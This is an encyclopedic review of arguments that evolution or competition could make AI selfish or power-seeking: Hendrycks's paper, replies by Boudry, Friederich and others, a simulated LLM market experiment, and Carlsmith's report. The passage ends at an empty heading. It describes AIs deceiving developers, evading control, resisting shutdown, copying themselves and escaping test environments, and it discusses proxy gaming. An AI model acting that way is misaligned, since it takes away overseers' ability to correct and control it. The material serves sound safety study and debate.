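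The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness is 1.25. The covariance is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, or 0.75 − (1.25 × 0.5) = 0.125. Dividing by 1.25 gives a rise of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because every copy matches its original.

If developers then retrain the new agents and correct a fifth of the 75 corner-cutting copies, 15 become cautious. That leaves 60 corner-cutters out of 125, or 48 percent. Selection still favours corner-cutting as strongly as before, but transmission more than cancels its effect. If developers don't retrain the agents but buyers prefer caution, companies might copy cautious agents 1.5 times and corner-cutters once. The corner-cutters' share would then fall to 40 percent.

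| Case | Effect of selection | Effect of transmission | New share of corner-cutters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers reward corner-cutting | +10 points | 0 | 60% |
| Buyers reward corner-cutting, and retraining corrects a fifth of the copies | +10 points | −12 points | 48% |
| Buyers reward caution | −10 points | 0 | 40% |

All three populations meet the three conditions as Hendrycks states them in the main text, so the equation does not determine which trait becomes more common. *Price's equation made clear* describes it as a mathematical identity, not a prediction of what will change. Hendrycks writes in the textbook that the equation lets us predict what happens once Lewontin's conditions apply, but we first have to find out or assume which traits spread and how faithfully they are passed on. He also acknowledges there that the equation does not explain why a trait leads to more offspring.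 The claim that selection favours selfish AIs therefore has to come from the premise about competition.

In the paper's appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which offspring must keep the variation "without developmental bias". Retraining is such a bias because it pushes copies towards caution, so AI development might meet the looser conditions in the main text but not the stricter ones.

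If the example continued for ten generations without retraining, the corner-cutters' small advantage would bring them to about 98 percent of the population. If developers corrected a fifth of the copies in every generation, the share would settle at 40 percent. Correcting at least a third would eliminate corner-cutting altogether, so developers would not have to correct every copy.

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), published on the blog Marginal Revolution soon after the paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that biology and economics have many formal models and asked why Hendrycks had not used one. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, but the paper contains no calculation that could produce such a figure.

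### Does competition reward dangerous AI?

Hendrycks's main historical evidence is a trend away from systems that people can understand. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The later program AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It played better than Deep Blue and could learn other games, but nobody could tell from its code why it chose a move. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had not planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

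This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that their systems became more selfish, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what its users want. The ChatGPT example is mixed evidence. The safeguards failed, but OpenAI had tried to make the model refuse such requests, so it had some reason to want a safer product.

Recommendation algorithms on social media are a better example. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), an opinion piece for TIME, Hendrycks argues that platforms keep and refine the algorithms that hold users' attention and discard the rest, so the most addictive survive. Competition therefore favours a harmful trait even if nobody intends the harm. But this harm falls short of catastrophe, and the platforms can change the algorithms whenever they choose.

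In the textbook, Hendrycks extends the argument from AIs to the companies that make them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 because it needed money. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which then came under commercial pressure itself. Hendrycks calls this evolutionary pressure, but adds that no "actual selection events" were involved. The researchers changed their behaviour because they expected to lose otherwise. This concession is important because people who foresee a harmful race, unlike animals undergoing natural selection, can try to agree on rules to stop it.

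These examples suggest that the premise about competition is most likely to hold for harms that buyers cannot see or do not suffer themselves. A buyer has good reason to reject an AI that visibly cheats them, but may not notice well-hidden cheating, and may not mind harm to others, such as a competitor's customers or workers who lose their jobs. Hendrycks similarly argues that a business that can deceive regulators without getting caught has an advantage over one that refuses to.

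### Would cooperation protect people?

Natural selection can produce animals that help one another. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and worker ants serve their colony without reproducing. Hendrycks asks whether the processes behind such behaviour would also make AIs treat people well. He thinks most of these processes would lead AIs to cooperate with one another but not with people.

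In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another and expects the favour back. Hendrycks thinks this would protect people only while they had something to offer AIs. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because ravens can offer little in return. In the textbook, he adds that a person might need hours to repay a favour that another AI could repay in seconds. AIs might also use reciprocity to divide people, by rewarding governments that sided with them against the rest of humanity.

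Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. According to the textbook, cooperation can arise this way only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing another agent's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. If c is 1 and b is 4, agents must know one another's reputations more than a quarter of the time. But a reputation for ruthlessness can also be useful, and an AI that knew people's secrets could threaten to ruin their reputations.

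Kin selection favours helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping can spread if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the recipient's gain and c is the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. AIs might have very similar copies to favour, but they are almost unrelated to people, who, as Hendrycks remarks, are much more closely related to cows.

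He states the rule backwards in the paper, writing that kin selection requires the cost-benefit ratio to be greater than relatedness. It has to be smaller, as he writes in the textbook. The mistake does not affect his conclusion, because under the correct rule a relatedness near zero still rules out kin selection between AIs and people. But a referee who knew evolutionary biology would probably have noticed the error.

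Group selection can favour cooperation when groups compete. The textbook's condition is b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups, so group selection works best with many small groups. Hendrycks doubts that AIs would include people in their groups unless people made those groups more successful. Those who cooperate within a group can also be cruel to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

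Hendrycks considers whether more intelligent AIs would also be more moral. He argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs that know them will act on them. He adds that even AIs that adopted a respectable moral theory might not protect people. A utilitarian AI, which aims to maximise total pleasure, might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. A Kantian AI would refuse to lie to people or kill them but might not care whether they flourished.

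Hendrycks makes a good case that people should not rely on AIs becoming kind by themselves, but his conclusion that AIs will be selfish is harder to support. His argument about reciprocity, in particular, applies once AIs are far more capable than people and no longer need them. Before then, people can offer an AI something very valuable in evolutionary terms, because they decide whether to copy the AI.

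### Remedies

Hendrycks proposes several kinds of protection and expects none to be enough alone. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that one may stop a danger that gets through another.

Developers can shape an AI's objectives by rewarding better behaviour in training, but the AI may respond with proxy gaming, earning the reward without behaving as intended. Even a well-designed reward could promote one value at the expense of others, so Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament". An AI would simulate delegates for several moral theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be true, and follow what the delegates negotiate. For instance, the utilitarian delegates might agree not to replace people if the Kantian delegates agreed that people's wellbeing should be maximised.

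**Internal safety.** Hendrycks wants tools for inspecting how an AI reaches its decisions, which could catch one that behaves well only under testing. He also wants an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the AI carries them out. Making AIs honest would help too, but an honest AI could still believe that a dangerous plan was safe. Hendrycks compares this to human self-deception, citing a survey in which 94 percent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

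**Institutions.** Even well-designed AIs could produce bad results together, as careful drivers can still cause a traffic jam. Hendrycks suggests that people help cooperative AIs form a "Leviathan", a coalition that would stop any single AI from seizing power. The coalition would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, or if its members turned on people. He also recommends regulating AI as strictly as aviation, without waiting for accidents, and withholding rights from AIs for several decades so people remain free to decide which ones spread. Above all, he wants companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure.

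In terms of the Price equation, retraining changes transmission, while regulation can change selection by making dangerous AIs less profitable. The proposals therefore fit the theory well, but they fit less well with Hendrycks's warnings that evolution will get around people's best efforts. The proposals can work only if evolution does not defeat every safeguard, in which case selfish AI is not inevitable. Hendrycks takes a middle position, that safeguards help but competition gradually weakens them. The paper has no data on how quickly this would happen.

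### The steps that carry the most weight

Much of the argument depends on treating people's choices as natural selection, though developers might seem to practise artificial selection, as breeders do when they choose which animals reproduce. Hendrycks rejects this distinction in the appendix, arguing that companies choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want, and that nearly all industrial AI development therefore already proceeds by natural selection.

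This makes the premise about AI development much easier to defend, but it weakens the link to selfishness. The fluke, the lion and the cuckoo evolved without anyone choosing their traits. If "natural selection" also covers a company picking the model its customers like best, those animals are no longer a reliable guide to what it will produce. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich later developed this point into an objection based on domestication.

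The word "selfish" has a similar problem. *Evolutionary Pressures*, on the AI Safety Book website, places the relevant selection at the level of information, where it "will tend to produce selfish behaviour". But this is true of every evolved thing, including the worker bee that dies defending its hive. The bee's altruism helps copies of its genes in other bees, which makes those genes selfish in Hendrycks's sense. Likewise, if people copied AIs that were loyal to them, an AI's design could spread because of its loyalty. Selfishness at the level of information is therefore compatible with very good behaviour towards people, and the argument is incomplete without a further reason to expect bad behaviour.

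Hendrycks's best answer is that people will gradually lose the ability to choose. In the TIME article, he imagines a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then spend the company's money. After months without a mistake, the executive checks its work less and gives it broader goals. Companies that hold back fall behind, until AIs run the economy and executives are in charge only in name. Each step is a sensible response to the one before. But the executive trusts the AI because it has been reliable, so competition has favoured reliability, or at least the appearance of it. The story leads to disaster only if AIs appear reliable when they aren't and nobody notices in time.

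### Publication history and popular versions

Hendrycks is the sole author and thanks eight people, including Woodside, for help and feedback. In a footnote, he addresses the paper to a wide audience. He revised it at least three times, once adding a remark that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had made after the first release. There is no public record of a journal or conference version. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a page for a Johns Hopkins University seminar, Revsine (2026) listed the fourth arXiv version in the space for the journal. Hendrycks cites the paper as a preprint in the textbook's reading list.

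The argument also appeared in the textbook that Hendrycks (2024) posted to arXiv in November 2024 and CRC Press published with a 2025 date. The textbook's chapter on collective action problems includes a long section on evolutionary pressures, quotes the paper and corrects Hamilton's rule. But the chapter is a new text, so its publication does not show that referees approved the paper.

Most people probably encountered the argument in a shorter version. Analytics India Magazine's *The Darwinian Tale of AI Ruling The World* reported that the paper had created a "buzz" online and was partly inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. The TIME article followed on 31 May 2023, shortly after many AI experts signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues restated the argument in their overview in June.

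The TIME article leaves out the paper's discussion of altruism and most of its remedies, keeping mainly the calls for regulation and for government funding of safety research. It is also more confident in places. In the paper, Hendrycks compares two hypothetical AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other deeply embedded in daily operations, and argues that the embedded one is more likely to survive. In TIME, he writes that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off." But a hospital or an army might well pay extra for an AI that it could turn off.

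## Replies to and tests of the evolutionary argument, 2024 to 2026

Hendrycks's evolutionary argument first appeared in peer-reviewed journals in papers by its critics. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher then at Ghent University, and Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen answered the preprint in *The Selfish Machine?*, written for a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The paper was online by autumn 2024 and is in the journal's 2025 volume. The special issue's editor announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum as a response to an "influential idea" that the editor thought had serious problems. In a popular version of the reply, Boudry credited Hendrycks with describing a clear and specific scenario, which many stories of AI doom lack.

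The journal's referees reviewed the criticism, so their approval doesn't extend to the preprint. Boudry and Friederich credit one anonymous reviewer with an observation about how often bacteria and similar microbes pass genes to one another instead of to their offspring. The observation slightly weakens a contrast the two philosophers draw between biology and AI.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

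Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They object that the conditions are only a minimum, so a process can meet them and still work very differently from evolution in the wild.

They describe the difference using a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose stricter conditions Hendrycks gives in his appendix. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a way evolution can be more or less typical, such as how closely offspring resemble their parents, or how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Animals that reproduce with small, random mutations are close to the typical case. Most computer viruses are marginal because they don't mutate, although some spread more than others. Empires are also marginal because they grow and shrink without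 clearly having offspring.

AI systems are far from the typical case. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so a new model inherits features from many earlier models. Engineers also replace whole designs, while biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this choice the most important difference. Breeders make the same kind of choice, even when they have to wait for random mutations.

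Foresight removes the usual reason to expect selfishness. In the wild, a trait spreads if it helps its bearer leave offspring, and staying alive and gathering resources help almost everywhere. A breeder, however, can reward any trait. Dog breeders have often favoured obedience, and owners tend to kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers the dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selfishness tends to follow only from blind selection, not from the broader kind that Hendrycks finds in AI development.

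They suggest domestication as a better comparison. A species is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard house cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. GPT-4 qualifies fully, because its developers decided what to build next. It did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself.

But Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Their argument therefore removes one reason to expect AI to be selfish by default, but it does not settle what kinds of AI people will choose to breed.

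### Competition, deception and going feral

Hendrycks answers the comparison with breeding by arguing that competition leaves companies little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear energy became safer under competition. Airlines want passengers to trust them, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulators also demanded safer aircraft and reactors.

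Aviation is a favourable example, though, because passengers bear much of the harm from a crash and can easily find out that one has happened, which is not true of every harm from AI. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has so many uses that regulators may struggle to list the ways it could fail, and that nobody fully understands how the systems work. But they point out that for most of history, breeders controlled what they selected without knowing about genes. The breeding example is less reassuring than this suggests, because breeding made some potato varieties poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene.

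An AI might also understand which traits its developers want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which deceives people to protect itself is already selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, deceptive tendencies would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them. This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but an AI might acquire dangerous goals in other ways. Boudry and Friederich set aside the arguments for those, including the argument from power-seeking.

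Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies varied, blind selection could favour systems that resisted being switched off, which Boudry and Friederich consider a grave danger. They add that highly intelligent AIs might instead escape human control by planning their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind.

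### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, three scientists took the feral case much more seriously in *Evolvable AI*, a Perspective (a form of position paper) in the American journal PNAS. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in evolution. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

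Both kinds of evolution already exist in computers. Engineers have bred solutions to difficult problems with "genetic algorithms" since the 1960s. In an experimental system called Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them. Researchers kept these programs inside a closed environment. Müller and colleagues think today's commercial AI is getting closer to the ecosystem stage, but they do not claim that it has reached it.

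They also think breeding AI could go wrong for a reason that doesn't apply to dogs and cattle. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, explains that farmers have selected for traits that don't affect their control over an animal's reproduction. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving them and escaping control.

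The Price equation makes this argument more precise. Let x be an AI's capability and y its ability to evade control, and suppose that fitness rises with capability, so that w = a + bx. If copies match their originals, selection changes the average of y by

Δȳ = b Cov(x, y)/w̄

Evasion therefore increases if it tends to go with capability, even though nobody rewards it. If developers also penalise evasion, so that w = a + bx − cy, the change becomes

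Δȳ = [b Cov(x, y) − c Var(y)]/w̄

where Var(y) is the variance of y, a measure of how much the AIs differ in evasion. Evasion now declines if the penalty is large enough. Much of the disagreement about breeding comes down to how closely the two traits go together, and whether developers can detect evasion well enough to penalise it.

Müller and colleagues add that imperfect control can backfire. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and a partial attempt to stop AIs from copying themselves could similarly favour those best at getting around it. Such AIs would not need human-level intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts with no intelligence at all. The institute's release therefore calls for "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. That standard would be very hard to meet for models that anyone can download.

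### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published Boudry's commentary and the reply to it in July 2026. The commentary condensed a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which compares runaway AI to the enchanted broom that the sorcerer's apprentice cannot stop from fetching water. Quillette published a version for general readers, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in May 2026. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disputes how close it is.

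One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the successful versions produce further ones. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that it is still selective breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

The Perspective had objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify an openly released model. Boudry replies that selection by many separate people still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers bred crops through countless separate decisions, and their different preferences changed the crops in different ways. If users select AIs that evade filters or attack computers, Boudry blames the users, much as he blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. This supports his claim that the selection isn't blind, but does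 little to reassure anyone worried about the damage.

Boudry also denies that greater intelligence brings a wish to escape, noting that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its skill gives it no means of escape. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can write code and use the internet.

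Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that testing will be "phenotypic", meaning that developers will judge complex systems by their behavior and may miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses. A developer who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, yet a million uses would produce about ten failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders always judged animals this way. That is true, but one dangerous dog can do only limited harm, so breeders could learn from such failures.

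In his essay, Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text because they continue stories of the kind they learned from, and that companies retrain models that do it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI leverage over people wherever it comes from, and that the AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself with inherited variation. Boudry answers that a deployed model has nothing at stake, since its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone, but he concedes that imitated deception can still be worrying. Müller and colleagues' argument doesn't require the AI to have a selfish motive, but it does require that misleading a user could lead to a population of competing copies, and their reply doesn't describe in detail how that would happen.

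Müller and colleagues cite two preprints to show that the danger is close, though they acknowledge that neither describes a consequence of evolution. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. In the other, they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. A reader commenting on Boudry's second essay raised a later incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases are evidence about escape and copying, but a Darwinian process also requires the copies to differ, pass on their differences and compete over many generations.

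Boudry expects feral AIs to appear eventually, through accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing AIs that copy themselves. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions one awkward exception, early humans, who hunted several large animals to extinction with the advantage of being far more intelligent than their prey. Boudry answers that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as people, so his optimism depends on the domesticated ones being both loyal and capable enough.

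The two sides also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration and conclude that society must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The passage they quote is weaker, and only rejects uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, such as the air pollution from fossil fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power. He makes an exception when the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, so the disagreement depends on how plausible the catastrophe is.

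The Perspective also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI had always been under human control. Müller and colleagues said they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

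### How the preprint figures in the exchange

The Perspective very probably cites Hendrycks. In their reply, Müller and colleagues stand by their argument about breeding, which they say invokes Hendrycks's preprint. They list the preprint as consulted on 12 November 2025, five months before the Perspective appeared, and the reply's other online sources as consulted in late May 2026.

The reply also uses Hendrycks as an authority, calling him a top expert on AI safety. It describes it as alarming that his "intuition" and its authors' own both favour immediate regulation. This is weak support because Hendrycks built his case partly on evolutionary biology, so agreement from evolutionary biologists who had read it is not independent confirmation. The reply, published in a peer-reviewed journal, used an unreviewed text as evidence of expert opinion, while the step from selection to selfishness,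 which Boudry and Friederich had attacked, remained in dispute.

Another response asked for a way to settle when AI becomes evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for five things:

- the system can create new instances of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- something changes them, such as rewriting or further training;
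- some versions do better than others, for example in tests or in the market;
- the system has access to the outside world, through a web browser or cloud computing, say.

They would require developers to record each system's ancestry and would forbid systems to acquire cloud computing on their own. The checklist would help with the dispute over the Darwin Gödel Machine, because each item is a question about a particular system. But the checklist includes tests and markets among the selection pressures, so it would not make the distinction Boudry wants between breeding and blind selection.

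### AIs that direct their own evolution

Boudry and Friederich suggested that self-improving AIs would plan their evolution instead of leaving it to chance. Two papers from 2026 model this possibility mathematically. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris replaces random mutation with deliberate design by earlier AIs. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao examine what happens if AIs aim for the wrong target when designing their successors.

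In Lo and Zhao's model, individuals choose between two actions, and the environment determines at random which one succeeds. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose it. A lineage in which everyone made the same choice would eventually die out. If a share f choose the first action instead, the lineage loses growth in each generation. The loss, in logarithmic terms, is

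p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the best share is 0.7, but the AIs judge new variants by a test that treats 0.5 as ideal. Once they reach 0.5, the loss is about 0.08, so the lineage grows roughly 8 percent less per generation than it could. Generating more variants gets them to 0.5 sooner but doesn't correct the target. In the model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake because it acts on actual results, not the test, but this may take a long time.

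Evolution can therefore go wrong even when it is directed. The model doesn't show that self-improving AIs would become selfish. In the model, "better" means faster growth, which isn't necessarily good for people.

### An experiment with a simulated market

By autumn 2026, the debate had also reached the journal *Philosophy of Science*, which published Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Most of the argument was still theoretical, but in the October 2026 preprint *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tried to provide a concrete example.

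They gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues then compared three conditions:

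- **Accuracy.** Agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer.
- **Tokens.** Agents paid 1 unit for each token they produced. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Wrong answers cost nothing.
- **Neutral.** There was no money, and the experimenters removed two agents at random each round.

In the two markets, agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the experimenters picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and asked the same language model to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". In the neutral condition, any agent could be the parent. Nobody told the agents the payment rules or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan a strategy.

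Agents initially lost about the same amount in both markets. The average agent in the accuracy market answered correctly 37 percent of the time and lost 215 units a round. The average agent in the token market used 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round. To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time in the accuracy market or use no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

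| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Significant change within the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | Yes, both |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | Yes, both |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | No, neither |

Prompts in the accuracy market came to include instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. One prompt in the token market read "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

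The neutral condition matters because rewriting might have changed the prompts in a particular direction even without selection, which would be a transmission effect in the Price equation. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, that could be chance, but it could also mean the model tends to write prompts that encourage more careful work. If so, rewriting may account for about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but token use was not, so Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute the rise in token use to selection.

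The token market gives clearer evidence. Its agents became less accurate, although wrong answers were not rewarded, while those in the neutral condition, if anything, improved. Agents that wrote less saved money but also did less of the working that helps a language model get arithmetic right. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selection for short answers also reduced accuracy, as the Price equation predicts for correlated traits.

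This result supports part of Müller and colleagues' argument about breeding. People can control which AIs reproduce, choose what to reward and still get a trait they didn't want. Boudry and Friederich make the same point with their potato example. The experiment did not test whether capability is linked to evading control in this way.

Pilgrim and colleagues write that the cheap, useless agents resemble those that Hendrycks calls selfish. They partly fit his broad definition, since their prompts spread while buyers got little in return. But the agents did not try to survive, gather resources or harm anyone, and they could not have known they were competing. The same copying process produced accurate agents when the market fined errors. Real customers who checked the answers would also stop paying for wrong ones, though Pilgrim and colleagues note that customers in some fields cannot or do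 not check.

The experiment took place in a designed market, so it does not show AI evolving outside one. The experimenters set the prices, removed bankrupt agents and arranged the copying, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot. Only the prompts evolved, while the underlying model stayed the same. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm, which Boudry and Friederich would class as domestication. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing others, as well as a market that puts a price on both accuracy and tokens.

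## "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (Carlsmith) and its published reviews

In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich set aside the argument from power-seeking, which doesn't depend on evolution. According to this argument, a capable AI with a flawed goal could try to gain power over people because power would help it reach that goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get a chance of about 5 percent that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

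Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The foundation asked a varied group of people to review it in writing and published the reviews of those who agreed, several with Carlsmith's replies. The reviewers' estimates of the risk ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent.

### Systems that plan and understand power

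The report is about AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith abbreviates to "APS":

- **Advanced capability.** The system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

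AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it uses the plan to pursue an objective of its own. But an APS system can be made of simpler parts that plan together, even though none of them plans alone. For example, one program might propose strategies for a company, another predict their profits, and a third predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal.

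Misaligned AI doesn't necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but engineers could find the fault and fix it. The system would be far more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up too, but unlike a power-seeking system, it doesn't try to spread.

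A hypothesis called instrumental convergence links flawed objectives to power-seeking. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system plans in pursuit of problematic objectives in some situations, we should expect it, "in general and by default", to seek power in some situations too. To the objection that most people aren't especially power-hungry, he replies that this reflects their circumstances. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

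### The six premises

Each premise assumes that the ones above it are true. The short names come from the questionnaire that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers.

| Premise | Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
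| High-impact failures | Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For timelines, Carlsmith relied mainly on his colleagues' forecasts and on expert opinion. He thought a probability below 10 percent would be oddly confident. He warned against trusting expert surveys too much, because the answers depended heavily on the wording. In 2017, for example, experts gave at least a 30 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but no more than a 10 percent chance that all labour would be automated by then.

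Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusually broad sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, he counts this as an incentive to make flammable tables. Developers could therefore have an incentive to build APS systems even if they would prefer something safer. The remaining 20 percent covers a future in which specialised programs do most of the valuable work without planning or strategic awareness. He took this possibility seriously because people have often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that many would have expected them to need.

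The argument that alignment is difficult rests partly on proxy gaming, which Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss, and partly on what Carlsmith calls problems with search. Developers search for a system that performs well by some measure, but the system they find may not have that measure as its goal. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most men aren't eager to donate sperm. Carlsmith still gave this premise a probability of only 40 percent. Developers only need a system to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and they could restrict what it can do. He also expected testing to reveal many problems before release.

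The threshold for high-impact failures is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, but doubted that people would respond well enough. He pointed out that climate change is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Some companies or governments might also keep using systems they know to be risky, which would pressure their competitors to do the same.

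Going from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power is a very large step, and Carlsmith thinks people would more likely than not prevent it. A system that wanted power would need computing resources, money, and control over either machines or human workers. It would also face much better defences than those of 2021. If AIs did take power against people's wishes, Carlsmith gives a high probability of catastrophe because he thinks they would be unlikely to create a good future. He does not rule out that people might one day rightly choose to share power with AIs.

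### What changing one premise does

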